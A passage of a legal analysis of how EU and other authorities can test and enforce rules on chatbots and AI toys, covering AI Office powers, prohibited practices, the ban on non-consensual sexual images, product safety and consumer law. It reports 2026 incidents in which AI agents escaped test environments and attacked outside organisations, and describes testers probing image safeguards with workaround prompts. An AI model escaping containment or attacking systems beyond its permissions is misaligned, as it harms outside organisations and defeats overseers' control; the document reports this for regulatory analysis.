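The most important powers that national authorities keep come from laws other than the AI Act. Article 75(1) makes the AI Office exclusively competent only for obligations "under this Regulation". Consumer law, data protection law and product safety law have their own enforcers, whose powers the amendment does not change. If OpenAI advertised ChatGPT with a misleading claim about its safety for teenagers, a national consumer authority could buy a subscription under a cover identity, test the claim and take action without first asking the AI Office.

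The consumer authority may get little help from the AI Office's file, however, because Article 75a(8) restricts information collected under that article to the purposes of the AI Act. If the AI Office ordered OpenAI to explain a safeguard, the office could not simply forward the explanation for use in an advertising case. The consumer authority would have to request the explanation from OpenAI under its own powers.

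### Testing a product in the AI Office's remit

A reasoned request must be based on facts, and the obvious way to get facts about a chatbot is to question it. Article 75 does not specify whether a national authority may question a chatbot when the AI Office is exclusively competent for it.

There is a good argument that an authority may gather evidence for a case that somebody else will decide. Parliament and the Council can hardly have meant to require well-founded reasons for its suspicion while forbidding it to look for them. Gathering evidence for somebody else's decision is arguably not supervision or enforcement under Article 75(1). The authority will also often have to make enquiries before it knows who is responsible for the case. An inspector who finds a companion app in an app store can't see whether the seller developed the model, rented it or belongs to the same group as the developer.

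The company could reply that a purchase under a cover identity is itself an act of supervision. Article 75(1b) would support its case. It gives national authorities the powers of the AI Act and Regulation 2019/1020 when they assist the AI Office, but only as far as that task requires. This provision would be unnecessary if they kept all those powers over these products anyway. Article 75a(5) also supports the company's case, because it provides for national officials to investigate when the AI Office asks them to.

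The company's argument seems strong against covert purchases and formal demands for information under the AI Act, but weak against ordinary use. Anyone, including an authority's officials, may ask a free chatbot a question and keep the answer. A careful authority could therefore collect its first evidence openly from a public account and send the AI Office an informal request. It could then offer to carry out covert tests on the AI Office's behalf under Article 75a(5).

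An authority has more freedom when it investigates a deployer. In the fake video case, it clearly has jurisdiction over the advertising agency, and it could examine how the agency used the tool and what the tool produced. It could then include what it learned about OpenAI's product in a request. But it should not use a consumer-law investigation as a pretext. Consumer-law powers exist only for breaches of consumer law, so a company that discovered the real purpose could challenge the whole purchase.

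### The AI Office's powers over systems

Article 75a gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority, including all eleven in Article 14(4) of Regulation 2019/1020. It may use them on its own initiative or after a complaint, even before it formally opens an investigation. Once it opens one, it must notify the company, so, as with national authorities, it makes sense to finish any undercover testing first.

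Article 75a adds two powers, neither of which is limited to high-risk systems. The AI Office can order a company to give access to its AI system and explain it. The article does not define how far this access goes, but it might give officials more than a customer account, such as a version that shows which filter blocked an answer. The AI Office can also order the company to keep all data and documents needed to assess compliance, which would help where the company normally deletes conversation records after 30 days.

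The AI Office can seek information from a company by simple request or by decision. The company may decline to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading. A decision requires the company to answer, and the company can challenge it before the EU's Court of Justice. The AI Office can use either method to obtain training data and source code, but still only for high-risk systems.

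Inspections can be remote or on site. Officials may enter premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, and they need a judge's authorisation where national law requires one. The premises must be in the EU, so officials can inspect an office in Dublin but not a data centre in Texas. They may examine data on any medium, which could let them use a computer in the Dublin office to read documents held abroad, though a company would probably contest that.

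The rules on inspections could hinder undercover tests by the AI Office, which must tell the provider the subject and purpose of an inspection. Article 75a(4) bases remote inspections partly on Article 74(5), which also allows authorities to take samples remotely. A company might therefore argue that an official who questions its chatbot from Brussels is conducting a remote inspection and must announce it, which would make a cover identity pointless.

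Buying a sample is better read as a separate power from inspection, because Article 75a(4) refers to points (d) and (e) of Article 14(4), on inspections and premises, but not to point (j), on test purchases. According to recital 33 of the European Union's amending regulation, the AI Office may rely on general powers that the new articles do not specify further, but it must not use them to get round the limits on the powers that those articles do specify. An official who behaves as a customer and sees only what a customer sees should be within those limits, but one who uses an account that the company created for inspectors is conducting an inspection.

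### The Commission's powers over models

A different part of the Act covers general-purpose models, and it gives only the Commission powers over them. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires and any further information needed to assess compliance. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, can ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work.

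Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, after consulting the board of national representatives. It may do so when the information it obtained under Article 91 is not enough to assess whether the provider complies, or when it is investigating systemic risks from one of the most capable models, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel.

For an evaluation, the Commission can require access through an API "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. Before asking for access, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. Evaluators could therefore test the model without any particular product's filters and instructions, which isn't possible with a test purchase. But the provider knows about the evaluation and could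 give them a different version from the one customers use.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Refusing a request for information is itself punishable.

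Several details depend on implementing rules, which the Commission adopts to put a law into practice. Article 92(6) requires such rules on how evaluations run and how the Commission selects outside experts. For systems, Article 75d(3) allows rules on a company's access to the AI Office's file. Implementing rules for the scientific panel are already in place. According to a recital on EUR-Lex, national market surveillance authorities should be able to ask the panel for help with their own enforcement, through arrangements that the AI Office provides. An authority without an AI laboratory could therefore get expert help with the bear, if its request is necessary and proportionate.

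### The information requests of 2026

The Commission's first known use of its powers over frontier developers began with incidents inside the companies that an inspector would not have seen by buying their chatbots. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

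Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported that the Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 1 August, a day before its enforcement powers began. The companies provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the investigation on 14 October.

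Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed in Dublin on the same day that the AI Office had sent requests, but did not name the companies. The requests concerned security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. Virkkunen had given the scientific panel more detail on 9 October, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The security questions included whether models run in environments that they cannot escape. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page, the panel was holding a special meeting on loss of control. It also discussed whether people will still be able to monitor advanced models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.

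By early December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission might do so in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission had also asked whether the agents had broken into any EU-based organisations.

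### Does the Act reach a model still in testing?

Lawyers have questioned whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because both happened during tests. They rely on Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models before release. A developer would add that the exemption clearly exists because companies need to provoke dangerous behaviour in a closed environment before release, and might do this less if every bad result could become a breach.

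People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Parts of the Act support this view. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from developing, selling or using a model, and to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. Under Recital 114, providers should evaluate such models "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". These duties would mean little if a developer could not breach them before release.

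The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data on its performance. OpenAI's agent reached the real world when it broke into Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI did not set out to test it there, so it would be a stretch to treat the accident as such a trial.

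The Commission's case therefore depends largely on whether the model was already on the market when it was tested. If it was, the exemption for activity before that point no longer applies, and the provider already had duties under Article 55. The Commission would then have to show only that the provider had managed the risk badly. If the model was unreleased, the Commission would have to make the more ambitious argument that the duties on systemic risk override the exemption. If the developer tested a new version of a model already on sale, the parties would have to argue about whether it counted as a new model.

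The Commission's case seems strong for released models and uncertain for unreleased ones. A narrow ruling for the companies would leave the Commission's powers over their chatbots intact, but even that ruling would stop it from supervising the most capable models in the months before release, when nobody outside the company can observe them.

### Central or national supervision

When the European Parliament and the Council of member states adopted the amendment, they gave their reasons for central supervision in its recitals. The Commission is already the only enforcer of the duties on models, so they argue in recital 31 that having it also supervise systems built by the same companies will make enforcement more coherent and effective. They make a similar argument in recital 32 for large platforms, which the Commission already supervises under the DSA, citing the platforms' reach and their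 potential to cause "complex and large societal harms". In recital 4, they warn more generally against overlapping supervision and divergent interpretations.

The coherence argument is persuasive when the fault could be in either the application or the model. If ChatGPT gives a child dangerous advice, the AI Office can examine the chatbot's filters and the model together. A national authority investigating the toy bear cannot extend its inquiry from the toy company to the developer. Separate supervision would also allow 27 countries to reach different conclusions about one chatbot, and its developer would have to answer each of them.

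In Recital 31, the same legislators left responsibility with national authorities where there is "specific sectoral supervision", which explains the exceptions for toys, banks and the police. Financial supervisors know how lending decisions work, and toy inspectors know how young children use toys. Under Recital 36, bodies that protect fundamental rights also keep their power to ask companies for information directly, where other laws allow it.

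This argument could also apply to general chatbots, although the legislators did not extend it to them. National officials speak the language in which a chatbot may fail, receive complaints from local parents and can start testing with a few conversations. If the AI Office is busy or declines a case, no other authority can enforce the AI Act against the provider. Recital 29 of the amendment partly acknowledges this risk by calling for the AI Office to have enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

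Under the AI Act, national authorities in the EU can no longer act directly on a model developer's own chatbot and apps. These products are the most likely to reveal something about the model, because no other company has added instructions or filters. Losing them is awkward for a small state with no privileged access to frontier models. National authorities can still act on AI teddy bears, bank chatbots and companion apps, where the model is harder to distinguish from what others have built around it. An authority in London or Seoul has no AI Office to defer to and can investigate ChatGPT under whatever national law applies.

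## What a test has to prove in law

An authority responsible for a product must still show that the company has breached a duty or that the product poses a risk that meets a legal definition. No EU law specifically forbids a toy to talk about matches. Officials who heard the talking bear explain how to light one would therefore have to show that the answer falls under a more general rule, such as the requirement that toys be safe, and prove everything else that rule requires.

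What officials need to record depends on which rule they are testing. To prove that a chatbot doesn't disclose that it is an AI, they need a record of the first screen a new user sees. To prove that its maker advertised it misleadingly, they need a copy of the advertisement as it appeared when they bought the subscription. Before they open an account, officials should therefore decide which rules to test.

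### Duties in force in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI changed several of the AI Act's dates. The dates below come from the European Union's published text of Articles 111 and 113, as amended.

| Duty or procedure | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First set of prohibited practices (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Bans on systems that make sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material (Article 5) | None | 2 December 2026 |
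| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system (Article 50(1)) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on generated content (Article 50(2)) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before 2 August |
| Procedure for systems presenting a risk (Article 79) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk requirements for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
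| High-risk requirements for regulated products, such as toys and medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, points out that the extra four months for marking generated content do not apply to the other transparency duties. The high-risk requirements were postponed for much longer. Recital 2 of the amendment attributes this postponement to late technical standards and member states' delays in setting up their authorities.

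Some high-risk systems will be exempt from the requirements even after the new dates. Under Article 111(2), a system already on the market by then has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt indefinitely if its design never changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

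The postponement also covers almost all of Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. Until December 2027, a company could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk, and that authorities therefore cannot use their extra powers over training data and source code. This argument follows quite naturally from the wording, though it looks awkward because Article 74, which grants those powers, already applies.

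When the requirements do apply, output tests will be most useful for accuracy. Article 15 requires providers to declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, so an authority can run prepared loan applications through a credit-scoring tool and compare the measured accuracy with the declared figure. A bias breach is harder to prove with output tests, because the Act requires providers to examine the training data for bias and take suitable measures against it. An inspector might send a recruitment tool pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and find that one group scores lower. That gap is a good reason to demand the provider's records, but the authority would have to find the breach in those records. Equality law might forbid the unequal result directly.

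### Manipulation and other prohibited practices

The prohibitions in Article 5 already apply to every AI system, including ordinary chatbots. Some are fairly easy to check from outside the system. For example, the Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work from biometric data such as facial expressions, except for medical or safety reasons. If a call-centre tool monitors staff through their webcams and labels someone "frustrated", an authority can prove most of the case with a screenshot and the product manual.

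Proving manipulation takes far more evidence. Article 5(1)(a) bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if those techniques meet two conditions. They must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) similarly bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

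If a companion app answers every goodbye with a plea to stay, an inspector can show that it does this 50 times out of 50, and that its pleas get stronger when the user claims to be 13. These results are decent evidence of a technique, and perhaps of exploiting age. They don't show that users stay longer because of the pleas, or that staying harms them. To show that, the authority would need the firm's usage data, complaints from parents and probably a psychologist's opinion. A toy bear that awarded virtual stars for climbing ever higher furniture would be an easier case, since the likely harm is obvious from the conversation.

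The Commission's 2025 guidelines on these prohibitions make providers responsible for some misuse by customers. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025), providers must not release a system that is "reasonably likely" to serve a prohibited purpose, and must adopt safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse. The guidelines don't bind the courts. Article 5 also requires a case-by-case assessment, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, so one bad conversation will rarely be enough to prove a breach.

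### Transparency duties

Article 50(1) requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The provider need not tell them if this is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. A test purchase can check this duty more completely than any other duty in the AI Act. The inspector opens an account, records every screen up to the first reply and looks for the disclosure, which must be clear and come no later than the first interaction.

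The exception is open to argument. A toy company might say that no reasonable person believes a plush bear is alive. A three-year-old may well believe it, so the authority could reply that the legal test should take account of the bear's intended users. Asking the bear whether it is a real friend would produce useful evidence, but a false answer is not in itself a breach if the company has made the bear's nature clear in some other way.

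Article 50(2) requires generated images, audio, video and text to carry a machine-readable mark that makes them detectable as artificial. An inspector can generate 100 pictures and look for marks, but some marks are readable only with the provider's own detection tool. If the inspector has that tool and finds no mark on any picture, the case for a breach is strong unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers systems that only assist with standard editing (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

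A mark that disappears when somebody crops or screenshots the picture is harder to judge, because the provider's method must be robust only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost and the state of the art. The authority would have to show that a better method was available, perhaps by putting competitors' pictures through the same cropping and compression.

Deployers have their own duties to disclose deepfakes and AI-generated publications on matters of public interest, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. Inspectors would test compliance by monitoring what the deployer publishes, since the tool that made the content may work perfectly. South Korea's AI Basic Act also requires companies to tell users about generative AI and label its output, so much the same tests would be useful there.

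### The ban on sexual images of real people, element by element

In January 2026, X's chatbot Grok caused an outcry when people used it to make sexualised images of women and children. Brandstätter and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU mulling ban on AI-generated non-consensual sexual images, tech chief says* that the European Commission was soon considering a ban on such tools. The ban took effect on 2 December. National authorities and the AI Office enforce it, and the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*.

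Article 5(1)(ba) forbids realistic output that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows that person in sexually explicit activities, if the person has not explicitly consented to the output. Cartoons and pictures of invented people fall outside the ban. Under Article 5(1b), the ban also does not cover edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the nature of the sexual activity, such as brightening an existing photograph.

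Under Article 5(1a), a provider whose system can produce such an image breaks the ban in only two situations. The first is that making these images is the system's intended purpose. The second is that the images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. These safeguards must reliably prevent the images and correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

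If an app promises to "undress anyone from one photo", its advertisements, its name and the menu of options on its home page are all evidence of its intended purpose, and a few test images would confirm that it works. The provider's safeguards hardly matter to this part of the ban, though a company that tried to collect the consent of everyone depicted might argue that its app made only lawful images.

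A general photo editor with an AI feature is not advertised for this use, so the authority has to prove every part of the second situation.

| Element | What an output test can show | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic intimate image of an identifiable person | Nearly everything | Sometimes an expert on whether the person is recognisable |
| No consent | Whether the app asks for consent | The depicted person's statement |
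| Reasonably foreseeable | That ordinary requests work | Earlier incidents, complaints and the company's own risk assessment |
| Reproducible | How often the same and similar requests work | Records showing whether the product changed during the tests |
| No significant technical modification | The tester's exact steps | Technical evidence if the tester altered files or settings |
| Inadequate prevention | How often the safeguards fail | The measures in place, and what comparable products use |
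| Inadequate correction | Whether a reported method still works later | Reports from others, and how the company dealt with them |

Using a stranger's photograph would wrong the stranger and might itself break the law, so the authority would normally use a photograph of an adult volunteer. But because the volunteer has consented, the test image isn't the kind the Act forbids. The authority can argue that the app didn't check for consent and had no information about it, so it would treat a stranger's photograph the same way. That is what matters for a duty on the product's design, and a court would probably accept the argument. If the authority used an invented face to avoid the problem, the company could reply that its filters are stricter for real people.

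The Act doesn't define "reproducible". It could mean that one exact request works repeatedly, or that ordinary users can get the same outcome in various ways, so the test should cover both. The inspector might make 60 plainly worded requests from three accounts over several days and record every result, including refusals. If 41 requests produce an image, the company can hardly dismiss the outcome as a fluke. If only one does, the inspector should repeat that request many times before drawing any conclusion.

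The test requests can include attempts to get round the safeguards. Recital 12 covers foreseeable ways of doing this, provided they need no significant technical modification. Describing the picture as a medical illustration would presumably count as foreseeable, while retraining the model on thousands of pornographic images would presumably be a significant modification. Add-on files for open-weight image models are harder to classify. Strangers publish these files, and anybody can install one in a few minutes without any skill, but it changes the model's behaviour a great deal. The text does not settle whether installing one is a "significant" modification. The company would argue that it is, because of the effect on the model, and the authority would argue that it is not, because installation is so easy.

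The adequacy of safeguards is the hardest element to prove from outside, because an inspector observes only their combined effect. Under recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. The recital's examples include cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters, usage restrictions and systems for detecting abuse. A high failure rate is persuasive evidence that the safeguards are inadequate, particularly if four competing editors refuse the same requests. A low failure rate supports the company, but the company would still have to explain an obvious omission, such as giving victims no way to report an image.

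"Reliably prevent" in the article is in some tension with "sufficiently reduce" in the recital. The authority would rely on the first phrase and the company on the second. The article is binding, but courts read it in light of the recitals, and no filter stops everything. Testers who get past the filter only rarely and after long effort are therefore unlikely to prove a breach, but they very probably would if plain requests often worked.

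An inspector can test part of the duty to correct misuse without the company's cooperation. The inspector reports a working method of misuse through the app's own complaint form and tries it again a month later. If the method still works, the authority has evidence that the company failed to act on a report. The company might show that it was halfway through a difficult repair, and recital 12 allows for how it distributed the system. A firm that runs an editor on its own servers can add a filter for every user, but one that published the weights has no control over copies already downloaded.

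A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. Testing the product does not show a particular user's purpose, so the authority would need that user's prompts, payments or messages. The separate ban on systems that make child sexual abuse material has the same structure, except that consent is irrelevant. Recital 13 recognises legitimate testing for compliance with that ban where national law provides a defence.

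The United Kingdom has used criminal law to deal with nudification tools. In October, the Home Office issued guidance to police on the new offences, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). A prosecutor there has to meet the criminal standard of proof, so the records of a test purchase would need to be careful enough to support that.

### Product safety: software, speech and mental health

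Product-safety law focuses on danger, which seems to fit the case of the bear and the matches better. The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires consumer products to be safe and fills gaps left by more specific laws. A safe product presents no risk, or only minimal risks that are acceptable for its use. The assessment must consider foreseeable use, vulnerable consumers such as children and, where relevant, the product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities". According to a recital, the Regulation also covers products made only for professionals once they have reached the consumer market. An AI tool designed for clinics that ends up in a public app store might be an example.

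The Regulation less clearly covers a chatbot sold without a physical product. Its definition of a product refers to an "item" and does not mention software, whereas the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which governs compensation for injured people, expressly lists software. A company could argue that legislators would have named software in the Regulation if they had meant to cover it. An authority would reply that "item" is a broad word, that the provision on learning functions plainly concerns software, and that consumers face the same danger whether they use the program in a device or through a browser. An authority does not need this argument for a toy with a chatbot inside, because the toy is a physical item.

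Toys also have their own law, the Toy Safety Directive of 2009, which requires that they not endanger users' health or safety in intended or foreseeable use, bearing in mind how children behave. A regulation will replace it from August 2030. The Council of the European Union's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2025) explains the new text. Recital 13 keeps a general safety requirement for hazards that no particular requirement covers, but recital 14 rules out particular requirements for hazards that come from AI, because toys containing AI must comply with the AI Act.

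Under the AI Act, a toy's AI system is high-risk only if it is a safety component or is itself the toy. The toy must also need a third-party conformity assessment on safety grounds. According to Recital 7 of the Digital Omnibus, a system doesn't become a safety component merely by being inside a regulated product. But the amended definition includes a component whose failure or malfunctioning endangers health and safety, so an authority could argue that a toy bear giving dangerous instructions has malfunctioned. The toy company would reply that the bear's conversation is entertainment with no safety function. Whoever is right, the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems in toys do not begin until August 2028.

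Until then, the authority's best argument is the general safety requirement. A six-year-old can be expected to ask about fire and to try what a friendly bear suggests, and could be burned. Toy law already takes children's behaviour into account, and a leaflet in the box that taught children to light matches would surely count against the toy. So the company wouldn't be very convincing if, as it might, it objected that toy law concerns properties of the object, such as sharp edges and flammable fur, and that the child would have to find the matches elsewhere. However, toy inspectors have no standards for deciding when a spoken answer is too dangerous, as they do for measuring flammability.

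Harm to mental health raises a different problem of proof. Recital 16 of the new toy law requires safety assessments of digitally connected toys to cover any risk to mental health, where appropriate, and the General Product Safety Regulation has a similar recital for connected products. A recording can prove that the bear tells a child it will be sad and alone when she goes to school, but the authority would need expert evidence on children of that age to prove that hearing this every morning for six months makes a child anxious. There may be no good long-term studies of a product that has been on sale for only a year. Safety law doesn't require officials to wait for injuries, since risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, but they still need some basis for estimating both.

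### Consumer law: false claims and missing warnings

Consumer law avoids some of these difficulties because an authority can judge a product against the company's own claims. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids traders to mislead consumers about a product's main characteristics, including its risks and expected results, or to leave out material information that the average consumer needs. Either practice breaches the directive only if it is likely to make the average consumer take a decision about buying or using the product that they would not otherwise have taken. If a practice is aimed at a particular group, such as teenagers, the authority considers the average member of that group.

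Article 12 of the Directive also eases the burden of proof for authorities. An authority can require a trader to produce evidence for a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or insufficient. If a firm advertises its companion app as "clinically proven to reduce loneliness", officials can require it to produce the clinical study instead of running their own.

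The clearest comparison of measured and claimed performance comes from the United States. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose content, which is close to guessing. According to the complaint, Workado said it had developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the underlying model had been built to classify academic writing. The FTC's order, made final that August, bars Workado from claiming that such products are effective unless it has competent and reliable evidence.

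The test was powerful because the claim was specific. If Workado had claimed only "high accuracy", the two sides could have argued about what counts as high. The choice of texts mattered too. Workado had advertised the tool for ordinary writing, so it was fair to test it on that, even though a test on academic abstracts might have produced a much better figure. An authority testing a chatbot should likewise take its questions from the uses that the company advertises.

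A marketing claim can fail in law without anyone testing the product's output. In its earlier case against DoNotPay, which marketed a "robot lawyer", the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, so the FTC did not have to establish how often the service was wrong.

In June 2025, Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It alleged that DeepSeek's chatbot did not warn users clearly and immediately enough that it could produce false or invented answers. To prove this, the authority mainly needed to see what a user sees when registering and typing a question. It did not have to measure how often the chatbot gave false answers, because it is common knowledge in the industry that every such chatbot gives some. By January 2026 the authority had closed the case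 after DeepSeek made binding commitments to give clearer warnings.

Commitments of this kind end an Italian case without a finding of infringement, so the DeepSeek case provides no ruling on how prominent a warning must be. It suggests that a consumer authority with no AI laboratory can take on a foreign developer over a free chatbot. Because the alleged breach was about information, the remedy was too. DeepSeek could meet its commitments on warnings even if its model went on inventing just as many answers, and an authority has little to challenge in this kind of case if a company displays a prominent warning from the start.

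### Dangerous advice that breaks no clear rule

Suppose a national authority tests the small firm's companion app, which is built on open weights and sold to adults. The tester poses as a lonely man with epilepsy who is tired of taking his tablets. The app encourages him to stop taking them at once, which can cause fatal seizures. It gives similar advice in 12 of 20 conversations. The firm tells every user that the companion is an AI, warns that it can be wrong and should not be used for medical advice, and has never advertised it for health.

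The duties considered so far offer little basis for acting against the app. It has disclosed what it is. Bad advice isn't a manipulative technique, and although the app might be exploiting a disability, 12 conversations in which it agrees with the user would be weak evidence of that. The app is not high-risk, and the requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The firm has made no false claim and has given a warning. Whether medical-device law applies depends largely on the purpose the maker intends, which here is companionship. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a system outside the prohibitions may still be unlawful under other laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation. But data protection law governs what the firm does with the man's medical history, and only indirectly what its app tells him to do.

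The remaining option is the AI Act's procedure for systems presenting a risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 79* page shows that the article takes its definition of risk from the general market surveillance Regulation, but limits it to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under that definition, a product presents a risk if its intended or foreseeable use could harm these interests more than is reasonable and acceptable. The app very likely meets this definition, because lonely people can be expected to talk to companion apps about their health, and those conversations could lead to a death.

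Meeting the definition only starts the procedure. Under the second paragraph of Article 79, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, an authority with sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk must evaluate whether it complies with all the Act's requirements and obligations. If the authority finds non-compliance, it requires corrective action, according to the European Commission's *Article 79* summary. In this case it would find no breach, so it would have no power under Article 79 to order a change to the app.

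The recitals differ on which AI systems authorities can act against. The recital on this procedure, reproduced by Springlex (2024), applies it to high-risk systems, prohibited systems, and systems that both breach the transparency rules and present a risk. The companion app is none of these. Recital 156 is wider, because it permits action against any AI system that presents a risk, but only "in accordance with this Regulation". Article 82 lets an authority act against a high-risk system that is dangerous even though it complies with the Act. Because that article is limited to high-risk systems, it is difficult to argue that legislators meant to give authorities the same power over all other systems.

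The authority could turn to the general Regulation instead. Article 16 of Regulation 2019/1020 requires measures against a product that is liable to compromise users' health or safety, even if it breaks no rule. The authority could argue that this covers the app, since the AI Act extends the Regulation to AI systems. The firm would answer, as in the dispute over source code, that the AI Act is the more specific law, and that Articles 79 and 82 would be pointless if officials could bypass them. It could add that every chatbot sometimes gives a dangerous answer, and that a company that has met every written duty needs to know what else it must do. The authority could fairly reply to this last point that product law has always needed a general safety rule for dangers that nobody wrote down in advance. But the firm probably has the better argument about how the two laws relate.

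The General Product Safety Regulation may therefore be the authority's best option. Recital 166 of the AI Act calls it a "safety net" for AI systems related to products that are not high-risk. That description fits a physical product such as a talking bear better than an app, so the authority would first have to show that software alone can be an "item". If it did, the 20 conversations and a neurologist's report on the danger of stopping the tablets would be strong evidence that the app is unsafe. The warning would count in the firm's favour, but a warning does not make a product safe if users will foreseeably ignore it, as a lonely man might after months of trusting his companion.

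## Tests of chatbots and AI toys on sale

In the best-documented cases, public authorities have typically questioned chatbots, while consumer groups, campaigners and journalists have questioned toys. In 2025, a consumer group tested a $99 teddy bear on sale to American families, and the bear explained step by step how to light a match. A year earlier, a public authority tested a companion app in the role of a therapist, and the app insisted that it was human.

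### Voting advice from four chatbots

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, tested four chatbots before the general election of 29 October 2025. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) mentions ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The press had already reported slanted, arbitrary and incorrect advice from chatbots. In a survey reported by the University of Amsterdam (2025), 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to use AI for political advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

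To judge the advice, the authority built voter profiles that each matched the positions of a particular party, as Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) explains. It based the profiles on statements used by StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established voting aids that compare a user's views with the parties' positions. It then asked the chatbots for a top three for each profile and checked whether the advice fitted the profile's party. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) puts the number of fictitious voters at 1,500.

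In over 56% of cases, the chatbots' top-ranked party was either the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, a left-wing alliance. For one chatbot the figure was over 80%, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *AP warns* (2025). Four other parties, including the Christian Democrats, almost never came first, even when a voter's views matched theirs exactly.

These shares are high given that the invented voters' profiles covered many parties. If the authority had divided the profiles equally among 12 parties, for example, a perfect voting aid would have put one of those two parties first in about 17% of cases. The authority described a "vacuum-cleaner effect", in which the chatbots sent most left-progressive profiles to GroenLinks-PvdA and most right-conservative ones to the PVV, and hardly ever recommended a party in the centre.

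The testers did not have to decide which party deserved a vote, because they could take the right answer in advance from the parties' published positions, which anyone can check. A voter who agreed with the Christian Democrats on everything almost never got them as first choice. A chatbot company could object that people also vote on leaders, trust and likely coalitions, so agreement with a list of statements isn't the only sensible basis for advice. The authority itself notes that StemWijzer and Kieskompas compare positions and do not tell anybody how to vote. But that objection hardly explains the result for the Christian Democrats.

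The providers had said they were taking measures to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice, but the test showed that these measures often failed. Van der Burgt, a researcher quoted by Euronews (2025), wanted chatbots to refuse to give voting advice, just as they already refuse to help with improvised weapons.

The study ended with a warning to voters and an appeal to providers, and found no breach of any law. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority issued a report examining risks of using AI chatbots* (2025) lists the inquiry as concluded on 21 October, the day the report came out. The authority was acting as the Dutch coordinator for algorithms and AI, whose task is to identify and report risks. It needed no special power to question public chatbots. In its February 2026 report, the authority complained that the Netherlands was far behind schedule in setting up supervision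 under the AI Act and that the necessary powers were still missing.

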